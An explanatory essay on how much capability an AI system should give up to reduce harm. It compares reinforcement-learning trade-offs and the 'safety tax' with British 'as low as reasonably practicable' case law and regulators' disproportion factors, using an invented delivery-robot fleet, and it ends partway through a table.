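# How much capability should an AI system give up to reduce harm

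## What is traded and what has to be decided

Making an AI system less harmful often makes it less useful. A delivery robot that slows down near pedestrians hits fewer of them but delivers fewer parcels. A chatbot with a strict filter gives less help to someone planning a poisoning, but it also turns away some chemistry students. Someone has to decide how much performance a system may lose for safety, and when its makers may stop trying to make it safer.

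Owners of mines, factories and nuclear plants in Britain have faced the same problem for decades. Safety law requires them to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard usually called ALARP. Researchers who train AI systems face the problem too, because they have to state in numbers what the system should aim for and how much harm it may do in the process. They mostly settle it by choosing a figure themselves.

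### Capability, harm and mitigation

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently it can perform them, in specific conditions. How much capability a restriction removes therefore depends on the conditions. For example, a speed cap may slow a robot considerably on an empty pavement but not in a crowd, where it could not have gone faster anyway.

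Harm means injury or loss to people, their property or their surroundings. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) illustrates the terms with a gas canister. The pressurized gas is the hazard and a violent rupture is the accident. A stronger wall lowers the risk, and a pressure release valve lowers it further.

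The wall and the valve are mitigations, which are measures that make harm less likely or less severe. In an AI system, a mitigation may be a filter on requests, a rule that a person must approve certain actions, or an extra round of training. It takes money, time and trouble, which British lawyers together call the sacrifice. It may also reduce the system's task performance, and this loss is its capability cost. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) calculates the loss by subtracting the system's score on a set of general tests after safety training from its score before. Researchers call the difference the "alignment tax" or "safety tax". It can be negative, which means the system's score improved.

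### Why safety often costs performance, and sometimes doesn't

Reducing harm can reduce capability partly because a mitigation that forbids some actions leaves the system fewer to choose from, and the best of the remaining actions can't be better than the best of the full set. If the system was already performing as well as it could and needed the forbidden actions to do so, its performance must fall. Forbidding actions it never took doesn't lower its performance.

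Mitigations are also imprecise. A sensor that stops a robot for children will sometimes stop it for a dustbin. Similarly, training a neural network for safety can impair its other skills, because it stores many skills in the same parameters. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces this observation back to image classifiers, which became more robust but less accurate when engineers trained them to withstand deliberately misleading pictures.

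Safety training does not always reduce capability, although the survey defines the safety tax as a loss that such training "inevitably" brings. A loss is unavoidable only if a system already performs as well as it can, and few real systems do. Measured losses in language models range from severe to none. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a technique that mostly lowered accuracy but improved both accuracy and safety on a set of maths problems.

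A medical example in *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows that harm can be reduced without losing any benefit. A disease kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 also has an 80% survival rate, but it cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%. Half of those it kills would have survived without treatment, so it harms 10% of patients, while treatment 1 harms none.

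Other reductions in harm require giving up only a little benefit. Richens and his co-authors also modelled doses of aripiprazole, a psychiatric drug, and measured harm against taking no drug at all. Compared with the dose that did most for symptoms, a somewhat lower one halved the expected harm and gave up 0.2% of the benefit. An even lower dose cut harm by 90% and gave up 2% of the benefit. This happens because the benefit curve is nearly flat around the most effective dose, while harm is still rising steeply. If designers tune an AI system for performance alone, it is likely to end up at a similar point, and the first reductions in harm may then require giving up much less performance than later ones.

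### Reinforcement learning in brief

Much of the technical work on this trade-off uses the language of reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training a system by reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that interacts with an environment. If the agent is a delivery robot, the environment is the street. At each moment the robot is in some state (its position, the people nearby, the parcels still on board) and takes an action, such as turning or braking. The environment changes in response. The robot's policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and the choice can be partly random.

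A reward function attaches a number to each action in each state: plus five for a parcel at the right door, say, and minus two hundred for a broken window. In training, an algorithm adjusts the policy towards behaviour that collects more reward in total. Because luck plays a part, the algorithm aims at the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes with each one weighted by its probability. If 99 trips in 100 earn £5 and the other one breaks a £200 window, a trip is worth 0.99 × £5 − 0.01 × £200, or £2.95. Over a whole run of T steps, the value of a policy π is

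V(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step and E stands for the expected value. The same vocabulary covers chatbots. There the policy is the model's way of producing text, and the reward often comes from people's ratings of its answers.

In the standard set-up, a single number combines everything good and bad about the robot's conduct. Some researchers hold that a single number is enough to express any goal, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. Murphy concludes that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

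Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object to how engineers arrive at the number. An engineer guesses at some rewards and penalties, trains the system, watches what it does and changes the figures, until the behaviour is "acceptable to the designer". Suppose a household robot then smashes a vase, and its owner asks why it didn't swerve. With a single score, the only answer available is that swerving came out 3.451 points worse. With a separate score for each objective, the owner could learn that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. He might then object that the robot had misjudged the odds, or accept the odds and say that a slight risk of annoying the dog was worth taking. With only the single score, he couldn't tell which objection applied.

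### The Pareto front

When performance and harm are scored separately, one policy is clearly better than another, or "dominates" it, if it is at least as good on both scores and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Among these policies, higher performance always comes with more harm.

If one option is both less safe and less capable than another, a developer can reject it without deciding how much risk is acceptable. *SafeRI* (2026) compares ways of making one image-and-text model safer. Two of them reached almost the same safety score, 88.88 and 88.85, but their scores for general ability were 67.64 and 44.95. The first is the better choice of the two, however much weight the developer gives to preventing harm. Richens and his co-authors describe the equivalent mistake in a single decision. They call an action "strictly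 harmful" if another action would have done at least as much good with less expected harm.

The scores alone don't determine which policy on the Pareto front is best. Hayes et al. write that the scores give only a partial ordering, and that choosing a policy requires further information about what matters more.

Engineers know only the best trade-offs among the policies they have found. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained language-model agents for safety, for helpfulness and for both at once, and each gain on one score came with a loss on the other. Yet his training data included behaviour that scored well on both, such as looking up the relevant facts and then offering the user clear options before acting. So a developer who reports that more safety would require giving up too much capability may be describing the limits of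 a training method, and a better method could reduce the loss.

### Five ways to run a fleet of delivery robots

An invented example lets us compare rules on the same figures. A company with a fleet of delivery robots can choose among five policies. Under A, the robots take the shortest routes at full speed. Under B, they slow down at crossings and school gates. Under C, they keep to walking pace wherever there are people. Under D, they go out only in quiet hours. Under E, they stay switched off. All amounts are in thousands of pounds a year.

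| Policy | Task value | Expected harm | Value lost, compared with the row above | Harm avoided, compared with the row above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: full speed | 1,000 | 100 | – | – |
| B: slow at crossings | 980 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| C: walking pace near people | 900 | 30 | 80 | 30 |
| D: quiet hours only | 740 | 10 | 160 | 20 |
| E: switched off | 0 | 0 | 740 | 10 |

All five policies are on the Pareto front. A sixth policy with a task value of 890 and expected harm of 35 would not be, because C has a higher task value and lower expected harm. Each step down the table gives up more value than the step before and avoids less harm. The drug example had the same pattern, in that the early reductions gave up less than the later ones, but real systems may not be this regular.

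The harm column is questionable because it values bruises, broken windows and possibly deaths in pounds, so that they can be compared with the value of parcels. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists the value of a human life among the "thorny normative judgments" in setting any limit on risk, and Hayes and his co-authors warn that many people may find it unacceptable to merge ethical and economic outcomes in one figure. The prices make the rules in the table comparable, but readers who reject them will want to interpret the harm column differently.

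### Three decisions

Suppose the company's engineer trains the robots with a penalty of 3,000 points for knocking someone over, where each point stands for £1. She may think a fall does £3,000 of damage, or she may think it does £1,000 of damage and that the company should take three times as much care as the damage alone would justify. The robots behave the same either way. By choosing the penalty herself, she has settled how to measure harm, how much performance to give up to reduce it, and who decides. These are separate decisions, and people can agree on one while disagreeing about another.

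The same expected harm can describe very different risks. A figure of 30 could mean six hundred £50 scrapes a year, or a 3% chance of a £1 million accident. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore measures how often harm occurs separately from how large the loss is. Measured harm also depends on the baseline. The table counts harm as zero when the fleet is switched off, but if vans would carry the parcels instead and hurt more people, running the robots might reduce harm overall.

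Philosophers and computer scientists disagree, even in principle, about what an outcome should be compared with to decide whether it harmed someone. Richens and his co-authors compare it with how well off the person would have been if the agent had taken some default action. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) compares it with a default level of well-being. Suppose a robot brings free samples to every house in a street except one. It has harmed the household it missed if the default is a robot that visits every house, but not if the default is the ordinary condition of having no free sample.

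Performance can be just as hard to measure. Plaut took his tests from an existing benchmark that graded helpfulness largely by whether the agent had finished the task safely. He removed the references to safety from the grading instructions. Leaving them in would have given a cautious agent extra marks for helpfulness and understated how much helpfulness it lost by being cautious.

The next decision is the tolerance, the number that sets how much performance may be lost or how much harm may remain. It can be a maximum level of harm, a minimum level of performance, or an exchange rate between the two. Richens et al. use an exchange rate called "harm aversion", λ, which requires 1 + λ units of benefit for every unit of harm, or two units when λ = 1. At λ = 100, the best dose of aripiprazole fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. A doctor can learn from the trial data what each dose does,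 but not which λ to use.

A tolerance can be too strict or too loose. Bragg and Habli point out that an over-protective balance of penalties and rewards may remove most of the benefit of using a learning system, while a liberal one may greatly increase the risk. They add that excessive constraints might sometimes make a system less safe by preventing the action that would have avoided an accident.

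Another question is who sets the number. Bragg and Habli ask whose values a system should reflect when people disagree about safety, privacy and liberty. Hayes and his co-authors complain that hand-tuned rewards put decision power "where it does not belong: with the engineers". Koessler and her co-authors want AI companies to start experimenting with limits on risk now, but think regulators are the most legitimate people to ultimately define them.

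There are four main positions on the tolerance itself. The British courts, following *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949, require a duty holder, meaning the person or firm legally bound to reduce a risk, to keep reducing it until the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk avoided. Supporters of plain proportionality would let the duty holder stop as soon as the next measure requires a sacrifice greater than the harm it prevents. A third group wants either a fixed limit on harm, however much must be given up to meet it, or harm reduced as far as possible. In most technical work, the designer picks a number and keeps it if the system's behaviour looks acceptable.

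## The courts' test: reduce risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate

The British test comes from a death in a Welsh coal mine. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a mass of rock fell from its side and killed him. The side was very hard fireclay, and the owner, the National Coal Board, had not propped or lined it. The rock gave way along a "glassy slant", a slippery surface that does not bind to the material next to it. There had been no outward sign of the slant.

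The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a summary of the judgment by the legal-advice organisation CASCAIDr, an owner who broke this duty could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach. Because the roadway had not been secure, the National Coal Board had to justify the breach, and a claimant did not have to show that the Board had been careless.

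The Board argued that the wall had looked strong and firm, and that if the law required props on this roadway, it would require them on every roadway in every mine, which would cost too much. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument in 1949. The Board had to prop only the roadways that needed it, and it had to find out which those were. More than half the roadways already had artificial supports, but the Board's officials had never considered whether it was reasonably practicable to support this one.

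The Board also wrongly compared the cost of propping every roadway with the danger in only one, although propping them all would have prevented falls in all of them. A robot company would make the same mistake if it compared the cost of slowing its whole fleet with the accidents at a single school gate.

Lord Justice Asquith described the calculation that the Board should have made, in a passage that the High Court's *Walsh v CP Hart & Sons Ltd* (2020) quotes in full. Before any accident happens, the owner must weigh the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner escapes liability by showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

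Asquith was interpreting an earlier case, *Coltness Iron Company v Sharp* (1938). An engineer at a mine had taken the guard off a machine to watch it run after a repair, and in those few minutes a passing workman slipped and caught his hand in the gears. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found for the company. Lord Atkin reasoned that the danger was brief and that any other protection would have been "so disproportionate" in time, trouble and expense. Asquith took "so disproportionate" to mean grossly disproportionate.

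Because the burden of proof is on the owner, the owner loses when evidence is missing. Under the gross disproportion test, the owner also loses when the evidence is good but the cost of a precaution is close to the value of the harm it would prevent. Suppose props cost £1,000 and would prevent £900 of expected harm. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would let the owner refuse them, but Asquith's test would require them because £900 is not insignificant beside £1,000.

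The court decided Edwards's case on the burden of proof. The other two judges, Tucker and Singleton, approved Lord Atkin's words but decided against the Board because it had brought no evidence that propping was impracticable. Only Asquith stated the gross disproportion test, and the Board would have lost even without that test.

### Marshall, the 1974 Act and Austin Rover

Five years later the House of Lords reached the opposite result on similar facts. In *Marshall v Gotham Co* (1954), a roof fall had killed a miner. The cause was again a hidden flaw, an unusual formation called slickenside that nobody knew how to detect. The claimant argued that the company could have propped every roof.

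Lord Mance recounts Lord Reid's reasoning in the UK Supreme Court's *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011). Lord Reid took into account that the danger was very rare and that props would have involved considerable, though not prohibitive, trouble and expense. He also considered that props would not have given anything like complete protection and might have given the miners a false sense of security. The company won, whereas the Coal Board had lost because it lacked evidence of this kind.

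The Lords in *Marshall* asked whether the precautions were disproportionate to the risk, and left out the word "gross". Lord Keith also doubted that the proportion between risk and sacrifice could settle the matter by itself. But the Lords probably didn't mean to lower the standard. Lord Reid said he agreed with Asquith, and added that because "men's lives may be at stake" judges should not lightly excuse an owner from a practicable precaution.

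Parliament used the same phrase in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Under section 2, employers must ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 gives them a similar duty towards other people whom the business may put at risk. Section 40 requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than they did. This is unusual in criminal law, where the prosecution normally has to prove every part of its case.

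The Act does not require employers to remove all risk. In *R v Chargot* (2008), Lord Hope explained that sections 2 and 3 of the Act prescribe a result and let the employer choose how to achieve it. He added that the duties cover only material risks, which a reasonable person would recognise and guard against.

*Austin Rover Group v HM Inspector of Factories* (1990) dealt with how foreseeable the danger must be. A flash fire killed a contractor's employee during the cleaning of a paint-spray booth at the carmaker's works, after the contractor's men disregarded safety instructions. The House of Lords cleared Austin Rover. Lord Goff said that a court must consider how likely the risk was to materialise, and weigh that likelihood against the cost and other measures needed to eliminate it. An accident that an employer could not reasonably have foreseen therefore counts for little or nothing when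 the court weighs risk against cost.

### "An unjustified gloss"

Mrs Baker worked in a knitting factory in Nottinghamshire. For 18 years from 1971, the noise around her was about 85 or 86 decibels, and she lost some of her hearing. A 1972 government code of practice set a limit of 90 decibels for an eight-hour day, with a warning that this would not necessarily remove all risk. The Court of Appeal held that her employer should have provided ear protectors from January 1978. Lady Justice Smith said that there must be "at least a substantial disproportion" before cost and difficulty could excuse an employer.

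The UK Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2011 by three votes to two. The majority held that safety is relative to the knowledge and standards of the time, and that an average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s. The factory was therefore not unsafe in the legal sense, and the employer needed no defence. Lord Mance still discussed the defence, and called Smith's requirement "an unjustified gloss" on an Act that required employers to show only that they had done all that was reasonably practicable.

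That remark does not bind other courts. In English law, only the reasoning needed for a decision is binding. Lord Dyson, also in the majority, said that the question of reasonable practicability did not arise, and he adopted the two paragraphs before the remark but not the remark. Lord Saville agreed with both men in a two-sentence judgment. Lord Kerr, dissenting, held that an employer did have to establish gross disproportion. So at most two of the five judges took Lord Mance's view.

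The result in Mrs Baker's case depended more on what counted as a risk than on the weight given to cost. The trial judge found no evidence that cost or difficulty ever justified not offering ear protection below 90 decibels. The employers won because an official limit had made the remaining harm acceptable. That harm was not negligible. A 1982 memorandum at Pretty Polly, another of the companies, put the risk of hearing damage after 40 years at 10% for 85 decibels and 21% for 90. Lord Kerr objected that the code contained no estimate of how many people would suffer below the limit, or how badly. He thought employers had treated the code, which its foreword called "a blueprint for action", as a reason to do nothing.

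Lower courts have since had to choose between Lord Mance and Asquith. In 2013 Lee Walsh, a driver's mate, fell about a metre from the back of a delivery van and seriously injured his head. The van's tail lift, a platform for lowering goods to the ground, was down. A county court judge followed Lord Mance, simply balanced the risk against the burden of precautions, and decided that telling staff to keep the lift raised while someone was in the van would not have been proportionate.

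The High Court overturned that decision in January 2020. Mr Justice Martin Spencer held that "a mere balancing act" was not enough, and that Parliament had intended the defence to apply only "in very limited circumstances". The employer could hardly call the instruction impracticable, since it had introduced the rule the month after the accident. The judge still reduced Mr Walsh's damages by half, because he had lowered the lift himself and should have known about the drop.

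On the burden of proof, he agreed with the county court that an injured person has to raise a precaution, unless it is clear and obvious, before the employer must explain why it was not reasonably practicable. Mr Walsh's barrister first mentioned hard hats and painted warning lines while questioning the employer's witness at the trial, so the employer had no fair chance to bring evidence about them.

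Gross disproportion was still the test in the High Court in 2020, though reform proposals in 2025 and 2026 have reopened the question. Courts can also favour precaution outside safety legislation. Gilles (2002), in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, reports that when English judges weigh costs and benefits in negligence cases, they often require a precaution unless its costs are disproportionately, "not merely marginally", greater than its benefits.

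### The European Commission's challenge

In Case C-127/05 the European Commission argued that the British rule, "so far as is reasonably practicable", was too lenient and broke a 1989 European directive. The directive gave employers a duty to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work". It let governments limit employers' responsibility only in cases resembling *force majeure*, meaning events beyond the employer's control.

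*"Reasonably practicable" clause flouts the framework directive*, published by the European trade unions' research institute (ETUI-REHS) in March 2007, supported the Commission. It objected mainly that the clause used a cost-benefit calculation to decide which physically possible precautions the law required. It also complained that British courts excused too much as unforeseeable. *R v HTM* (2006) arose after two trained workers died when they moved a 9.1-metre lighting tower into power cables 7.5 metres above a road. In its defence, the employer cited their training and the written instructions at the foot of the tower. The institute argued that the employer could have used shorter towers or laid out the site differently.

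The British government answered that an absolute duty would be unrealistic and that the directive left civil and criminal liability to each country. It also said that Britain had a lower accident rate than the European average. ETUI-REHS thought the figures unreliable. A 2006 report by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, had estimated that 1,300 accidents per 100,000 workers caused at least three days' absence, but employers had reported only 412. Even accurate figures would not have shown that the clause lowered Britain's accident rate, because inspection, insurance and the mix of industries also affect it.

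The European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's case in June 2007. It held that the directive did not make employers liable regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not shown that the British clause breached the directive. British employers could still rely on the clause, but the ruling did not settle how far the sacrifice must exceed the risk.

### Why tilt the scales towards safety

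One reason to give an injury more weight than the cost of preventing it is that the two fall on different people. The mine owner keeps the money saved on props, and the timberman bears the danger. If the owner may refuse any precaution that costs even slightly more than the harm it prevents, he can save himself £1,000 by imposing £900 worth of harm on the timberman, without asking him and perhaps without compensating him. Compensation is also a poor remedy for someone who is dead or can't prove what caused the injury.

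This argument is strongest for bystanders, such as a pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot that brings her no benefit. It is weaker for miners, who earn wages from the mine, and weaker still where the people at risk are also the ones who benefit. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine may be harmed by a bad answer, but may also be harmed by an over-cautious refusal.

The courts consider dangers that a precaution creates. Lord Reid took account of the false sense of security that props might give. In Mr Walsh's case, the employer argued that pedestrians might walk into a raised tail lift, and the judge considered the point before dismissing it as somewhat fanciful. By analogy, the maker of a chatbot could count the harm that wrongful refusals cause. But Asquith's "money, time or trouble" describes an owner's sacrifices, and the courts in these cases did not decide how to count benefits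 that customers lose when a product becomes safer.

Another reason to tilt the test toward safety is that duty holders weigh the cost against the risk themselves, and they have a motive to understate the risk. The UK Supreme Court's judgment in Mrs Baker's case contains some evidence of this. The textile group Courtaulds opposed European plans for compulsory protection at 85 decibels on economic grounds, although it knew by early 1983 that such noise could damage some workers' hearing. The trial judge found that nobody at the company had tried to establish the actual risks at different noise levels. An acoustics expert testified that he had advised employers on how to comply with the code, not on how to avoid foreseeable harm.

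If an owner habitually puts the risk at a third of its true size, requiring him to spend up to three times what his estimate justifies cancels the error. But the same rule would make an honest owner spend too much. Putting the burden of proof on the owner deals with the problem more directly, because an owner who has not investigated is likely to lose. Lord Clarke, who dissented with Lord Kerr, made a related argument about what "safe" should mean. He thought the law should give employers every incentive to investigate dangers, because they are better placed than workers to do so and to insure against them.

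Supporters of the tilt also point out that estimates of risk are often poor. Before Mr Walsh's accident, a safety consultant had scored each hazard from 1 to 5 for both probability and severity, then multiplied the two scores. Getting into the back of the van scored 3 × 2 = 6, a medium risk, but that assessment overlooked the danger of falling back out. On a second form, working at height scored 3 × 4 = 12, a high risk, but the rating was lowered to medium on the assumption that staff would follow a written safe system of work, which did not yet exist.

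But poor estimates alone don't justify a tilt toward precaution. Suppose a precaution costs £100,000 and the owner thinks it is equally likely to prevent £40,000 or £120,000 of harm. The expected benefit is £80,000, so a plain comparison still lets him refuse. To require the precaution, one must also hold that failing to protect people who needed it is worse than wasting money on people who didn't. Lord Reid's remark about men's lives suggests this view. It is a moral judgment, and an opponent may reply that a high enough price on injury and death already includes it.

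### Hindsight and the missing number

Judges usually apply the test after someone has been hurt, when the danger may look more obvious than it did before. Lord Saville thought the dissenting judgments in Mrs Baker's case relied significantly on hindsight and would unduly burden employers. In Mr Walsh's case, the county court judge treated the new rule about the tail lift as a lesson learned from the accident, while the High Court treated it as evidence that the rule had been practicable all along. An employer that improves its safety rules after an accident may therefore strengthen the case against it.

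Defenders of the test can answer that Asquith told owners to weigh risk against cost before the accident, and that judges can put themselves in that position, as they did in *Marshall*, where a man had died and the company still won. The 1974 Act also allows prosecution for exposing people to a risk, whether or not anyone is injured. But accidents have often prompted enforcement. The legal scholar Diana Kloss, quoted by ETUI-REHS, wrote in 1998 that about 1% of the factory inspectorate's accident investigations led to prosecution, and that prosecutions were more likely to follow an accident than a routine inspection. Even if judges try to ignore hindsight, they still mostly see cases in which something went wrong.

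Another objection is that the courts have never said how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. For the robot fleet described earlier, moving from policy B to policy C gives up £80,000 of value to avoid £30,000 of harm, a ratio of about 2.7. Moving from C to D gives up £160,000 to avoid £20,000, a ratio of 8. If the company only had to compare the two amounts, it could stop at B. Under Asquith's test it may have to go on to C or even D, and it can't be sure until a judge decides. An engineer would also have to turn "gross" into a number before training a robot to apply the test.

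The vagueness has a purpose. Tucker said in 1949 that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. A single ratio for all risks would give cost the same weight whether the likely harm was a death or a bruise. Lord Keith thought that no general rule could safely measure whether an employer had done enough. If a ratio were published, some duty holders might also adjust their estimates until a precaution appeared to cost just too much. But mine owners and engineers have to decide before a court does, so regulators have suggested figures.

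## How regulators put numbers on gross disproportion

Two British regulators, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), have published figures for gross disproportion. The figures are mainly for the regulators' own inspectors and don't bind the courts. HSE says it has no algorithm for deciding when a disproportion is gross, so inspectors must judge each case separately. An inspector who uses the figures needs to know how large the risk is, what the harm is worth in money, and how many times that amount the duty holder should be prepared to spend.

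### Three bands of risk

HSE's tolerability of risk framework sorts risks into three bands by a person's yearly chance of death. HSE introduced the framework for nuclear power stations and developed it in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA) gives the boundaries in *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026). A risk above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is unacceptable except for extraordinary reasons. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both groups. Anything in between is tolerable only if the duty holder has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable.

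ONR's current guide, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (October 2025), compares broadly acceptable risks to those of crossing the road or taking a routine flight. Unacceptable risks are too high even for people in the most dangerous jobs, such as offshore fishing.

The legal duty applies in all three bands. ONR points out that a risk can be unacceptable even when the duty holder has done everything reasonably practicable, and that a duty holder may still have more to do about a broadly acceptable risk. But ONR doesn't usually press for improvements in this lowest band.

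Regulators also consider societal risk, which depends on how many people a single accident could harm. UKOPA says that for pipelines, this usually matters more than the risk to any one neighbour.

### The value of preventing a fatality

To compare a measure's cost with its benefit, an inspector needs both in pounds. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost of a fatal injury at work at £2,264,000. About £1.7 million of that is the human cost, and the rest covers items such as lost production, medical care and administration. UKOPA uses £2.5 million, which it calculated by adjusting HSE's 2001 figure of £1 million for inflation. UKOPA tells pipeline operators to treat £2.5 million as a minimum.

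These amounts are prices for small reductions in risk, not the worth of a particular person's life. HSE took its early figures from the transport department, which had studied how much people would pay for safety. If a million people would each pay £2 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of death, together they would pay £2 million to prevent, on average, one death.

A duty holder may refuse a measure if

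cost of the measure ÷ money value of the harm it prevents > disproportion factor

A disproportion factor of 1 gives an ordinary cost-benefit test, while at a factor of 10 the duty holder must spend up to £10 to prevent £1 of harm.

*Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft HSE checklist for inspectors on UKOPA's website, includes a worked example. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. Its probability is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years, so the chance of an explosion in that time is about 1 in 4,000. HSE valued a death at £1.25 million, a serious injury at £140,000 and a slight one at £11,000. Multiplying these values by the number of casualties and by 1 in 4,000 gives £6,250 for the deaths, £1,400 for the serious injuries and £550 for the slight ones, so eliminating the risk is worth £8,200.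 HSE thought a disproportion factor above 10 unlikely, so the company might have to spend up to about £82,000, and it would have to justify using a smaller factor.

That amount may seem small for 20 lives because the probability is very small. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, however, calls it "obviously proportionate" to spend £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people, without stating how likely the explosion is. At the probability and the value per death in the checklist, preventing those deaths is worth £46,875. The £1 million is 21 times as much, so under a factor of 10 the company could refuse to spend it. Even if injuries added a third to the benefit, the cost would still be 16 times the benefit. Anyone who finds the spending obviously right must be assuming that the explosion is more likely, or that a rare disaster deserves more weight than the formula gives it.

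### Where the factors of 2, 3 and 10 come from

The best-known factors date from the 1980s public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. ONR attributes them to John Locke, a former director general of HSE. He suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and, for risks to the public, about 2 when the risk was low and about 10 when it was higher. ONR gives no calculation behind these figures, and HSE calls them rules of thumb.

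HSE's division for hazardous installations, such as chemical works, later tied the factor to the tolerability bands. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* told inspectors to use a factor of at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for risks close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary with unacceptable risk. The division suggested 2 as an alternative to 1 because the estimates are so rough that a ratio of 2 may not differ significantly from a ratio of 1.

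Between the two boundaries, inspectors had to use their judgement. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites where a major accident could happen, said it was "still unclear" how the factor should change with risk. It added that inspectors might raise the factor if there were hospitals, many children or many elderly people nearby.

HSE has since withdrawn both documents. In June 2025, HSE said it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors and would republish the tolerability framework without changing its principles. It named no new factors. ONR's guide still reports Locke's figures, and UKOPA recommends a factor of 10 to pipeline companies that have not established their own. According to UKOPA, Ireland's energy regulator requires a factor of at least 2 and a robust justification for anything below 10.

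The nuclear guidance may change too. In a March 2026 statement, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), a minister promised an independent expert panel to review how the nuclear industry and its regulators interpret the tolerability framework. ONR has also been revising its general safety principles and expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026).

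The company with the delivery robots couldn't tell from its table which factor to use. The table values the harm from robots at full speed (policy A) at £100,000 a year. If all of that harm were deaths, it would be about 0.044 deaths a year at HSE's current value, or one every 23 years. If the risk were spread evenly over 44,000 residents, each would face a 1 in a million risk of death a year, which is the boundary of broadly acceptable risk, where HSE's factor was 1 or 2. If it were spread over only 440 people along one busy route, each would face a 1 in 10,000 risk a year, which is the boundary of unacceptable risk, where the factor was at least 10.

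### Good practice, uncertainty and time

Inspectors check whether a duty holder follows relevant good practice before they consider any cost-benefit calculation. Good practice means the controls that normally reduce similar risks far enough. HSE treated it as the minimum, so a duty holder could not use a calculation to justify doing less, although it could choose a different measure that was at least as effective. Where good practice fully covers a hazard, no calculation is necessary. ONR notes that good practice has no basis in legislation, but that a regulator's view of it is likely to persuade a court.

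Good practice is less helpful with new technology. ONR treats it as only a starting point for novel risks, and HSE finds cost-benefit analysis useful mainly where good practice is missing, out of date or a poor fit. The maker of a new kind of robot or AI model would therefore depend on cost-benefit analysis more than a gas pipeline owner does, but would have fewer past accidents to estimate the risk from.

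HSE warned that estimates of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so it expects a sensitivity analysis, in which the duty holder repeats the calculation with different plausible inputs. According to UKOPA's copy of the draft checklist, if the inputs are uncertain by a factor of 3, a ratio less than three times the disproportion factor is not compelling evidence that the duty holder may refuse the measure. With a disproportion factor of 10, the ratio would have to reach about 30. Given uncertainties this large, it may matter little whether the disproportion factor is 2 or 3.

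One of UKOPA's invented examples has a borderline result. Protective slabs over 300 metres of a rural pipeline would cost £375,000, or £9,375 a year over 40 years. They would prevent about one casualty every 2,700 years, at a cost of £25.35 million per casualty prevented. Dividing that by £2.5 million gives a ratio of 10.1. UKOPA tells the operator to check that all its assumptions are cautious before deciding against the slabs.

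The assumed lifetime has a large effect on the ratio. If the pipeline had 10 years left, the slabs would cost £37,500 a year and the ratio would be about 40. A duty holder could exploit this by claiming that a plant will close soon. ONR may accept a short remaining life as a reason not to make an improvement, but only if the end date is irrevocably fixed and, typically, no more than ten years away.

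Costs and benefits also arise at different times, and economists usually discount later ones, or give them less weight. HSE discounts costs at 3.5% a year but safety benefits at only 1.5%, because it expects people to value safety more as living standards rise. A cost of £1,000 in 25 years' time then counts as £423 today, whereas £1,000 of harm prevented in the same year counts as £689. Discounting therefore strengthens the case for measures whose costs come late and weakens it for those that require a large payment at the start, though a single rate of 3.5% would weaken it more.

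### Two baselines for the robot fleet

The policy the robot company must adopt depends on both the disproportion factor and the baseline with which it compares each policy. The company could compare each policy with the next less cautious one, or compare them all with A. The step from C to D has a ratio of 8, but moving from A to D gives up £260,000 of value to avoid £90,000 of harm, a ratio of 2.89.

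| Policy | Ratio compared with the row above | Ratio compared with policy A |
|---|---:|---:|
| B: slow at crossings | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: walking pace near people | 2.67 | 1.43 |
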